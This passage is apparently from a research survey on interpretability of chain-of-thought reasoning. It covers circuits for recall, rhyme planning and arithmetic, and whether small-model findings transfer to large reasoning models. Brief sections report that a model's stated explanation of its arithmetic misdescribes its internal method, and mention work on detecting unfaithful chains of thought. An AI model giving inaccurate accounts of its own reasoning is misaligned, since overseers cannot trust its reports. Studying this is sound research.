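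The researchers estimate that this method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one position rather than another. This is a serious gap for studying written reasoning, because a forward pass has to find the right earlier result in the text.

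Scale is another problem, because each graph explains only one output token and a reasoning model may write thousands. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) therefore traces only selected tokens of the reasoning. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling.

### Recall, rhyme and addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital. So a single forward pass looks up the state and then its capital, although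 it also uses a shortcut. If the model had written "Texas" first, the next pass would only have had to look up the capital.

A single pass can also prepare for text that comes much later. The researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. They also influenced words before the rhyme, such as "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, activating the features for a different word at the line break made the next line end with that word 70% of the time.

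In the original poem, the same intervention had no effect at later positions. The later passes apparently retrieve the plan from the line break through attention, so a decision can affect many passes without appearing in the text until the end. The depth limit still applies, as it does to any hidden result. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

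To add 36 and 59, the model computes two things in parallel. One group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another determines from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum must end in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

This explanation is wrong about the internal computation, but the model wrote it after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. The example therefore doesn't show that a model ignores a method it writes out in advance.

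The features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 are also active when no sum is written out, such as when the model predicts the end time of an astronomical observation in a table, or the publication year of a journal's 36th volume by adding 36 to 1959. In the journal example, replacing them with the features for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A mechanism this general would probably also be active during the arithmetic in a chain of thought, though these experiments did not test that.

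### Arithmetic from many rough rules

Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in Llama3-8B, which treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token and so can answer "226 − 68 =" in one forward pass. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Feedforward layers in the second half of the network then build up the answer there, and probes could read it reliably only from layer 16 on.

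About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, perform most of this computation. Each follows a rough rule. One neuron, for instance, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more probable. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. Many of these rules each make the answer, 158, a little more probable. Together they usually make it the most probable token, though no single rule determines it.

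To test this, the researchers sorted the neurons by rule and disabled one group at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the disabled group's rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. We would expect disabling one group to remove only part of the accuracy if many rules contribute to each answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage of training they examined, so the rules had not replaced an earlier, more systematic method.

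The model's mistakes also fit this account. Plenty of rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker than on problems it got right. However, the researchers defined the types of rule themselves, and a model that splits numbers into single digits might do arithmetic differently.

When a model isn't allowed to write out intermediate steps, a single forward pass has to produce the whole answer from such rules. A written step like "7 × 6 =" is also a direct arithmetic question, so the same kind of mechanism plausibly produces the answer, but the problem is small enough for the rules to be reliable.

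### Circuits that work from earlier text

The clearest example of a circuit that repeats one update per written token is still the two-layer model of Cabannes and colleagues. Its two attention heads fetch the next input for each update. Blocking either head from attending to its target reduced accuracy to near chance, while blocking all attention except to those two targets left accuracy perfect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the circuit to compute its answers. The circuit also carries over to other tasks. Models first trained for 200 rounds on a different step-by-step calculation needed fewer than 300 rounds in total to learn parity, compared with about 1,000 from scratch.

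Zhang, Du and colleagues looked for the components that hold the current state of a calculation in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025). They trained a model similar to GPT-2 to multiply elements of a 60-element group and write the running product after each one. Patching showed that the last few feedforward layers matter most at the position of the last written product. The final feedforward layer provides 72% of the support for the correct next product. The researchers could match 90% of its neurons to a particular product. Each of these neurons becomes active whenever the previous product and the next element combine to give its product, whatever came earlier in the sequence.

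They then falsified parts of the written text. Changing older products hardly affected the next one, but changing the most recent product lowered accuracy to 1.7%. Multiplying a wrong group element by the right one always gives a wrong result, so this drop is expected if the network simply updates the last product it wrote.

Training can weaken this dependence. After the researchers trained the model on text with errors in the latest product, it gave the right next product 89.6% of the time despite such errors. Probes suggest that it recovered the true previous product from activations computed in earlier passes. When they trained it on text with some products missing, probes at the last position could detect the next three products, and the later ones appeared in higher layers. The same architecture can therefore do one update per pass or prepare several, depending on its training text.

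The model could not repeat its update indefinitely, though. After training on sequences of up to 20 elements, it got 99% of 20-element sequences completely right, but only 24% of 24-element sequences and none of the 30-element sequences.

In larger models trained on ordinary text, the circuits are harder to separate. Dutta and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B puzzles about invented creatures, such as whether Max is bright, given that Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses, and tumpuses are bright. The model wrote out the chain from Max to lempus to tumpus to bright. In roughly the first half of the network, attention heads passed information between related names, so that the prompt's information about tumpuses became available for lempuses. From the 16th layer onwards, several heads at once produced the next word of the answer.

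Some of these heads took the word from the model's own reasoning, while others took it from the question or from the worked examples in the prompt. The model used its reasoning more at some steps than at others. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model can return to an earlier source when a written digit looks wrong.

Some of the heads resemble induction heads, the best-known copying mechanism in transformers. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains that an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a model has written "27 × 6 = 162" and later writes "27 × 6 =" again, such a head can supply the 162 without multiplication.

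In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on short maths word problems with and without a chain of thought. They then tried to transfer the effect of the written reasoning by copying the outputs of attention heads from the run with a chain of thought into the run without one, at the point just after "The answer is". Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect. Patching a selected set of heads together moved the predictions toward those made after written reasoning, while patching in random activations did not.

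The patched activations come from passes that had already processed some of the written steps, so they may have carried an intermediate result or the answer. But activations from a different problem had a weaker effect in the same direction, which suggests that part of the signal isn't specific to the problem. Disabling the selected heads reduced accuracy and disrupted other abilities, such as the model's ability to keep the worked example in the prompt separate from the question. These heads therefore seem to support reasoning in several ways, rather than forming a circuit for one operation.

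### One multiplication, answered at once and written out

Llama3-8B can give the product of 27 and 36, which is 972, as a single token, so the answer has to come from one forward pass. The model's real rules are numerous and untidy, but a simplified example shows how rough rules could be enough. Suppose one group of neurons makes results between 950 and 1,000 more likely, another does the same for results ending in 2 (because 7 × 6 ends in 2), and a third for multiples of 9. The only number that satisfies all three rules is 972.

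A model that writes numbers digit by digit can work more systematically. Starting from the right, it needs the following.

| Digit of the answer | Products of digits | Carry from the right | Total | Carry to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 33 | 4 | 37 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

The written digits don't contain the carries. A written 2 could be the last digit of 42 or 12, so the pass that writes the next digit, 7, has to get the carry of 4 from hidden activations or work it out again.

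Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied a two-layer model that does this for pairs of four-digit numbers. In the first layer, attention heads attend to one pair of digits at a time and store information about their product at that position. In the second layer, heads at the answer positions collect the relevant products. Much of the evidence for this scheme comes from attention patterns, which *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) considers insufficient for showing causal importance. But probes also read the running totals (the fourth column in the table) much more accurately from this model than from one that had failed to learn the task.

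The successful two-layer model was first trained with written steps, which the researchers gradually removed, and it reached 100% accuracy. The same design trained only on answers stayed below 1%, as did a 12-layer version. Adding a training signal for the running totals also worked, without any written steps. Two layers were therefore deep enough, but the models trained only on answers lacked a way to learn the method. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line. When the digit products are laid out in a grid, a network of 321 parameters that repeats a local rule is enough.

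Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to write out long multiplication. In their format, the example begins with 27 × 6, continues with 27 × 30, and ends by adding the two results. Some of the passes along the way would be these. (A number may take more than one pass, depending on how the model splits it into tokens.)

| The text so far ends with | The model writes | What it has to do |
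|---|---|---|
| 7 × 6 = | 42 | Recall a product |
| 7 × 6 = 42, digit | 2 | Copy a digit |
| 2 × 6 = 12, digit | 6 | Fetch the earlier carry of 4, add it to 12 and keep the last digit |
| Result of 27 × 6 = | 162 | Put the last carry and the two digits in order |
| Result of 27 × 6 = 162. Calculate | 27 × 30 | Choose the next step |
| 162 + 810 = | 972 | Add two written results |

Most of these operations are simple, and the model now writes the carry in the text. Some neurons may also be dedicated to carries. Pan and colleagues cite Rai and Yao, who found neurons in Llama-2 that activate for partial results such as carried values.

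Zhu, Wang and Sui tested whether the model uses what it writes by changing one number in each of 9,999 written multiplications of four-digit numbers and letting the model continue. In 7,383 cases, the final answer matched what it would be if every later step used the new number. In the small example, changing the first carry from 4 to 5 would change the next digit from 6 to 7, the partial result from 162 to 172, and the answer from 972 to 982.

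Nearly half of the 2,616 failures involved shortcuts, usually when the model multiplied by 0 or 1. For example, after writing out the digits of 7967 × 1, it can copy 7967 from the question and ignore any change to those digits. Another 767 failures were mistakes in the final addition, and only 6 came from copying a partial result incorrectly. The model thus seems to copy much more reliably than it adds, although it had trained heavily on this one format.

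The wording mattered much less than the numbers. Models that learned from a version without words such as "digit" and "carry" did about as well or better. The procedure in this task never changes, so the model never has to work out what to do next, and the result doesn't show that the words in ordinary reasoning are useless.

### Executing a step and choosing the next one

After "7 × 6 =", the model has to execute a step, and only 42 is right. After "27 × 6 = 162", it has to choose the next step, which could be to compute 27 × 30, check the 162, or switch to 27 × 36 = 27 × 40 − 27 × 4. Several of the interventions change either how steps are chosen or what they produce, but not both. Changing a written carry alters the numbers that follow, but the model still goes through the same steps in the same order. Changing the planned rhyme alters how the line ends, but the model still writes a coherent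 line that leads to the new ending.

Within a single forward pass, Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly has separate representations of the operation to perform and the concept to apply it to. On prompts asking for the opposite of "small", when Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a word meaning small. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of hot. Both changes worked in English, French and Chinese, although the first required activating the new features at about six times their normal strength.

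When the model is given (4 + 5) × 3, the features that add 4 and 5 push it toward writing 9, but they also feed the multiplication that leads to 27. Other features, which respond to the form of the expression, favour the multiplication. The same addition mechanism could presumably lead the model to write the 9 in some contexts and only use it internally in others. In that case, the choice of what to write would determine how much computation happens inside the forward pass.

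There is good evidence that executing and choosing are distinct things that forward passes do, but little evidence that different parts of the network do them. The two are nearly separate in the two-layer model of Cabannes and colleagues, where the attention heads select the next input and the last feedforward network performs the update. Dutta and colleagues expected to find distinct circuits in Llama-2 for deciding, copying and inferring, but the sets of heads overlapped substantially.

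Researchers understand how models execute a step much better than how they choose one, partly because of the tasks they study. In parity, group multiplication and long multiplication, the next step is always fixed. On open problems, a model has to decide which method to try and when to check its work. Plans and doubts had some of the largest effects in the experiments of Bogdan and colleagues. Steering vectors can trigger such choices, and reinforcement learning seems to affect them more than it affects execution. But researchers can use a vector to make a model backtrack without learning how the network determines that backtracking would help.

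*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removed one step at a time from four reasoning models' chains of thought and measured how probable the later steps remained. It found signs that the first and last steps have special influence, and that models may refer back to the question in the middle and later stages. But the method measures influence between pieces of text, so it can't identify the model components responsible for that influence.

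A reader can check a written calculation, such as 7 × 6 = 42, without knowing what rules the network used to get the answer. A choice is harder to check because the text usually shows only the option the model took and may leave out what influenced it, such as the unmentioned hints in Macar and colleagues' experiments.

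## How far do circuits found in small models inform us about reasoning models?

Most well-understood circuits come from small models answering a short question in one forward pass. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that few studies have searched for circuits directly in models with more than about 8 billion parameters.

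To predict a large reasoning model's behavior from these circuits, we have to assume that it uses the same circuits that small models use to answer in a single pass. For instance, Llama3-8B subtracts by combining many rough rules. If a reasoning model uses the same rules for every subtraction in a long calculation, we might hope to predict where it will go wrong.

A circuit found in a small model may not explain how a reasoning model does the same task. The circuit may depend on the wording of the question. A larger model may do the task by other means, or training to reason may have changed the circuit. Even if the reasoning model has the same circuit, its answer depends on how thousands of forward passes combine.

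### One function, several mechanisms

Philosophers call a function multiply realizable if different mechanisms can carry it out. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, for example. In the table puzzle, one network could follow the table six steps forward from 3, and another could go four steps back. Both would answer 7, so we can't tell from their answers which method each uses, but we can find out by intervening on the table. The backward method uses the entries for 9, 2, 5 and 7, so if we made 2 lead to 1 instead of 9, it would get stuck, while the forward method would still reach 7.

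Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers need to say in what sense two models share a circuit. The two circuits must at least do the same job, and they may also form at the same stage of training, sit in similar layers, connect to similar components or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights.

Trott studied when and in which layer a very simple kind of attention head, one that attends to the previous token, forms during training. The study used Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same data, and covered nine training runs at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads consistently appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their layer varied from run to run. So the same type of head recurs across these models, but its layer in one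 model is a poor guide to its layer even in another run of the same design. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

### The extrapolator's circle

To confirm that a reasoning model uses the same circuit as a small model, we would have to find the circuit in the reasoning model, and then we wouldn't need the small one. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Biologists face it when they use animals to learn about humans. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, suggests that many problems in language-model research are also questions about the limits of extrapolation.

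According to *Models and mechanisms*, a solution to the problem of extrapolation has to justify extrapolation even when the model organism and the target differ in relevant ways, and it has to work with limited information about the target. Steel proposes comparative process tracing. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) summarises this method as learning the mechanism in the model organism step by step, then comparing it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ.

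Steel's main example is aflatoxins, toxins produced by mould. They cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes it too. To find out which animal was the better model for humans, researchers compared how the three species break the toxins down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the toxins very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better model without tracing the whole process in humans.

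Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that one comparison can be enough if every effect has to pass through a bottleneck near the end of the process. Researchers can then check whether the effect reaches that point in the target. If it does, any earlier differences did not block it.

Written text is a partial bottleneck of this kind in a standard transformer. Results from the top of the network reach the bottom only as tokens, but later passes also read cached activations, and looped models can add further routes. Researchers could, for example, change a written carry in a small model and in a large reasoning model, and compare how often this changes the final answer. They wouldn't need to find the large model's multiplication circuit first.

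Such a comparison should focus on the stages most likely to differ. A reasoning model may split numbers into tokens differently, take its inputs from its own text instead of the question, or react differently to a written result that looks wrong. Steel also warns that an intervention can change the causal structure it acts on. In one example, an irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year, which at first helped poor labourers too. Landowners then found it better to rent harvesting machines, and the labourers lost work. Altering a written digit may likewise change the causal structure if it makes the network attend elsewhere, as seemed to happen in Kang and colleagues' addition experiments.

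Khosrowi argues that comparative process tracing works better for explaining past effects than for predicting new ones, at least when researchers rely on observational statistics. Before anyone hands out mosquito nets in a region, statistics from that region can't show whether people will sleep under them or fish with them, although asking people may help. Similarly, circuits may help explain an error a reasoning model has made, but give little indication of what the model will do after another round of training.

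Incomplete knowledge of a mechanism can also lead to wrong predictions. Howick and colleagues describe drugs that doctors expected to prevent sudden deaths because they reduced irregular heartbeats. The drugs also activated a mechanism that nobody had suspected. In a trial, 4.5% of the patients who took one of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo.

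Unlike doctors, interpretability researchers can run any experiment they like on an open reasoning model, so for these models the extrapolator's circle is mostly a matter of effort and compute. For closed models it is a real barrier. Some claims may not require any comparison of mechanisms. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) suggests that extrapolation can sometimes work without process tracing. For example, limits on serial depth follow from the architecture, whatever the weights are.

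### Circuits can change with the wording

Even within one model, a circuit found for one variant of a task sometimes fails to carry over to another variant. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different variants of the same task, measuring overlap as the number of important connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap for each combination of model and task was between 0.30 and 0.66. At an overlap of 0.5, two circuits of equal size share two thirds of their connections.

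Circuits that overlap moderately can still do the same job, but some don't. On a task that requires tracking which property belongs to which thing, a circuit for one variant reproduced 93% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's performance on that variant. A circuit for another variant reproduced only 39% of that performance.

The result also depends on how finely researchers divide up the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and feedforward blocks were much more consistent across examples of a task than circuits made of neurons or learned features. But the more consistent circuits were also less specific to their task, so a circuit that appears everywhere may be too general to predict anything about a particular task. The study covered models of up to 4 billion parameters, and this tradeoff may disappear in larger ones.

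### From smaller to larger models

The best evidence that an algorithm can persist across model sizes comes from a simple language task. A model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use that information to direct attention away from "John", and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name.

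*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found this algorithm in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm stayed stable through training while individual heads changed. In the smallest of these models, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after 30 billion, but the model continued to do the task.

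Circuits can also support predictions about new tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used the circuit for the same name task in GPT-2 Small to make accurate predictions about a more complex task in GPT-2 Medium. But both models are tiny by current standards. Tigges and colleagues also warn that complex tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, and hard mathematics problems certainly do.

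Shao and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They scored the importance of each attention head and feedforward block in a small model, then trained a matrix to convert these scores into scores for a larger model's components. During training, they ran the larger model with each component's activation partly replaced by one from a corrupted input. They adjusted the matrix so that the high-scoring components were enough to preserve the model's normal output.

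They measured faithfulness as

(circuit's performance − corrupted model's performance) / (full model's performance − corrupted model's performance).

For example, if the full model scores 4, the corrupted model 1 and the circuit 3.4, faithfulness is 0.8. It can exceed 1 if the circuit outperforms the full model. The table shows average faithfulness across circuit sizes on a multiple-choice task. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of the improvement over a random matrix the transferred circuit achieved.

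| Small model → larger model | Random matrix | Transferred circuit | Circuit found directly | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
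| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The reported percentages make transfer look better than it was because they include what a random matrix achieves. The 103% is also less impressive than it sounds because the circuit found directly in that 3B model was weak. Very little transferred between the Qwen models on this task, even though they belong to the same family.

More encouragingly, a matrix trained on five tasks often worked on a sixth. For the 1B and 3B Llama models, circuits transferred this way averaged 0.44 across tasks, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly. This method is a practical way out of the extrapolator's circle, because experiments on some tasks in the large model help justify a prediction about another task. It still requires access to the large model's activations, and all the tests used short questions that the models answered without written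 reasoning.

### A study of chain-of-thought features at two sizes

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on GSM8K problems. They used two prompts, one with three worked examples before the problem and one with only the problem. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations at the last token of each prompt into features. They then copied 20 features from the run with worked examples into the run without them, and measured how the log-probability of the correct answer changed.

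The copied features consistently made the right answer more probable in the 2.8B model, but their effects in the 70M model varied widely and were often harmful. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting produces more useful and interpretable internal features, but only in a large enough model.

However, the researchers chose the 20 features whose activations differed most between the two prompts, and randomly chosen features often did better. In one comparison, their measure of the model's confidence in the right answer rose from 1.2 to 4.3 with random features. The researchers interpret this as a sign that useful information is spread widely. They therefore did not isolate a small set of reasoning features to look for in another model.

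A higher probability doesn't mean the model solved the problem, either. Raising the natural logarithm of a probability by 3.2 multiplies the probability by about 25, which would turn one in a million into one in 40,000. The measurements also come from layer 2 at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The features might represent the presence of worked examples or the expected format of the answer.

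The study is therefore weak evidence about how models reason in text, especially since neither model was trained to reason at length. But it does illustrate a limit on transfer, because a very small model may have no relevant mechanism to find. Tigges and colleagues had a similar problem with Pythia-70M, which never learned the task with John and Mary.

### Before and after reasoning training

Park and colleagues made the closest comparison of circuits before and after reasoning training. They report that about two thirds of the attention heads in the base model's circuit, and all of its feedforward blocks, remained active after distillation. They conclude that the new heads extend the existing machinery instead of replacing it. Shao and colleagues cite Prakash and others, who found that fine-tuning often strengthens existing mechanisms.

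The missing third is hard to interpret because each model begins its answers differently, so the two circuits came from different text. Even within a single model, with no further training, circuits for two variants of one task can overlap by only about two thirds. One figure counts connections and the other counts heads, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the change in wording might account for much of the apparent change in the circuit.

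The ablation results also differ between model sizes. When Park and colleagues disabled heads from a circuit for trivia questions, the distilled 1.5B model scored zero on all four reasoning benchmarks. In the distilled 7B model, the corresponding test changed scores by at most 10 points and raised them on both sets of AIME problems. Although the two models had the same kind of training, the smaller model's results would have been a very poor predictor of the larger model's.

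Many of a base model's circuits probably survive reasoning training. Researchers recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning by steering base models at the right moments, which fits this view. But hardly anyone has traced a well-understood circuit, such as the one for addition, through reinforcement learning and into a long chain of thought.

### Why knowing the step isn't enough

Suppose all these problems are solved and we know exactly how a reasoning model carries out each step. In the simple model used earlier for agents, where any mistake ruins the answer, n independent steps, each with accuracy p, all succeed with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, all 100 steps in a 100-step answer succeed 37% of the time. At 99.9%, they all succeed 90% of the time.

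A small error in our estimate of p therefore becomes a large error in the prediction. If we know that accuracy per step is between 98.5% and 99.5%, success over 100 steps could be from 22% to 61%. Circuit studies are rarely this precise. For example, the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B reproduced 96% of the full model's performance, which counts as a very good result.

The formula fails when a model corrects its own errors, and the circuits for the individual steps would not show whether it does. Suppose two models have identical circuits for each step and get each step right 99% of the time. The first never checks its work, while the second catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they spread. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error in the second model's work, so it solves 90% of the 100-step problems, compared with 37% for the first.

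### Models that make more mistakes after mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the assumption that accuracy per step stays constant. Each model received a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole-number values from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their values to a running total. If "plant" is 35 and "chair" is −50, the total after both is −15. The researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so the models only had to execute the steps.

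Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models did the first step almost perfectly when they answered without reasoning. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

One reason is that models get worse as the text gets longer. To look for a second reason, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from training to predict likely text, since a history full of mistakes makes another mistake a likely continuation. Larger models coped better with long histories, but even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100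 after a correct history, got worse as errors were added.

Qwen3's thinking models did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may have reasoned from scratch each turn because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and removing the history also helped models without thinking. The thinking models may therefore have stayed accurate because they did not use the earlier answers. The experiment altered only those answers, so it doesn't show how the models handle mistakes within their current chain of thought.

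The experiment also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not process more than six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro processed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 processed 432 and GPT-5 processed 2,176. If the simple formula held, Gemini's accuracy would be about 99.8% per step and GPT-5's about 99.99%. But these figures also reflect any checking the models did, which the experiment can't separate from the accuracy of the steps themselves.

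This task is simpler than most of what reasoning models do, because the plan is known and a network could in principle add the sums in parallel. Yet accuracy on one step did not reliably predict accuracy over many. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models stay accurate for more steps because they have redundant circuits that reduce errors. They could not reproduce the advantage by taking a majority vote among a smaller model's answers, so the explanation remains uncertain. If it is right, a small model could contain the same basic circuit but lack the extra copies that make a larger model reliable.

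### Tracing circuits through sampled text

Most of the efficient methods for finding circuits use gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a component. Since gradients can't pass through sampled tokens, these methods usually stop at the end of one forward pass. *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients*, a forum post, proposes to get around this with a technique from reinforcement learning.

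The method gives each component a dial, z. At z = 1 the component works normally, and at z = 0 it produces the activation it would have on a corrupted input. The aim is to find out how turning the dial changes the average outcome over all the chains of thought the model might write. The policy gradient theorem gives this as

d/dz (average outcome) = average of [outcome × d/dz log P(chain of thought)].

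Suppose a component affects only whether the model checks its work, and the model does this half the time. It reaches the right answer in 90% of the attempts with a check and 50% of those without one. Turning up the dial makes checking more likely, at a rate of 0.2 per unit of z. The log-probability of an attempt then changes at a rate of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if it contains a check, and −0.4 if it doesn't. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average is

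0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08.

This is correct because each additional check raises the chance of success by 0.4, and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The method credits the component for its effect on the answer even though the component acted much earlier, through a word the model generated. The full procedure would average these gradients over several settings of the dial, as existing methods do.

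The estimate is noisy. In this example, it takes about 1,000 sampled attempts to measure the 0.08 with a standard error of 0.01. If the component had the same influence on 100 other choices that don't affect the answer, the same precision would take roughly 100 times as many attempts. Reinforcement learning researchers have ways to reduce such noise, but a chain of thought can contain thousands of choices.

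The post's author had not implemented the method and said it was difficult to do efficiently with open-source software. A commenter worried that long chains of thought are too chaotic, because small changes early on lead to completely different text. The author replied that if the system is that chaotic, no method will estimate the average well. Alternatively, only the gradient estimate may be chaotic, and then generating many attempts with and without the component and comparing them may work better.

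Even if the method worked, it would only identify components that affect the average outcome. It wouldn't explain why checking helped on a particular problem. A component that helps one strategy and harms another could also score near zero.

### Are the parts enough?

There is a good case for continuing to study circuits for single steps, because every written token comes from a forward pass, including the tokens that plan or check. If a model gets 27 × 36 wrong and checks it by repeating the multiplication, it may use the same circuit and make the same mistake. Computing 27 × 40 − 27 × 4 is more likely to reveal the error because it involves different products. Knowing the circuits could help predict which mistakes a model's checks will miss. These circuits also matter for carrying out a plan, which Sinha and colleagues argue is often where models fail on long tasks.

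The argument against applying small-model circuits to reasoning models is that much of what distinguishes reasoning models depends on how they combine steps. A plan works by guiding later sentences, and backtracking helps only if the new approach turns out better. Researchers can measure these effects by resampling whole chains of thought, but a circuit for one token doesn't contain them. A small model that answers immediately can't plan in writing or backtrack.

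Some of the strategy also happens within single forward passes. Some forward pass makes the word "Wait" more probable, and researchers may well find a circuit for it. That circuit could show what triggers backtracking, but whether backtracking was a good idea depends on what the model writes next. The circuit for a step is probably the right place to look for the cause of a particular wrong calculation, but the way reasoning models combine steps seems more important for explaining why they solve so many more hard problems.

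### Which claims carry over?

The table sorts claims from small models by how well they are likely to apply to a large reasoning model.

| Kind of claim | Transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A standard transformer has a fixed limit on serial depth per pass | Well | It follows from the architecture, though the limit itself has to be recalculated for each model |
| Models have heads that attend to the previous token or copy earlier text | Well | Such heads form in models of many sizes and are useful for predicting almost any text |
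| Models solve a simple task with a particular algorithm | Fairly well within a family | The algorithm can persist while its components change, but researchers have tested few tasks |
| Models do arithmetic with a particular set of rules | Poorly without further tests | The rules may depend on how the model splits up numbers and on which steps it writes down |
| A particular head or neuron does a particular job | Poorly | Its role can change between training runs, between sizes and during training |
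| A model will solve a long problem with a certain probability | Not at all from the circuit alone | Success depends on how errors spread and how often the model corrects them |
| A model will plan, check or backtrack at a certain point | Not at all from models that answer immediately | Such models never make these choices in writing |

Comparative process tracing could strengthen some of the weaker claims, such as those about the rough rules for subtraction in Llama3-8B. Researchers could find problems where these rules give little support to the right answer, then place them inside the chain of thought of an open reasoning model. If the model makes more mistakes on them than on other subtractions of similar size, it probably uses similar rules. If it doesn't, researchers could check whether it splits the numbers differently or breaks the subtraction into smaller written steps.
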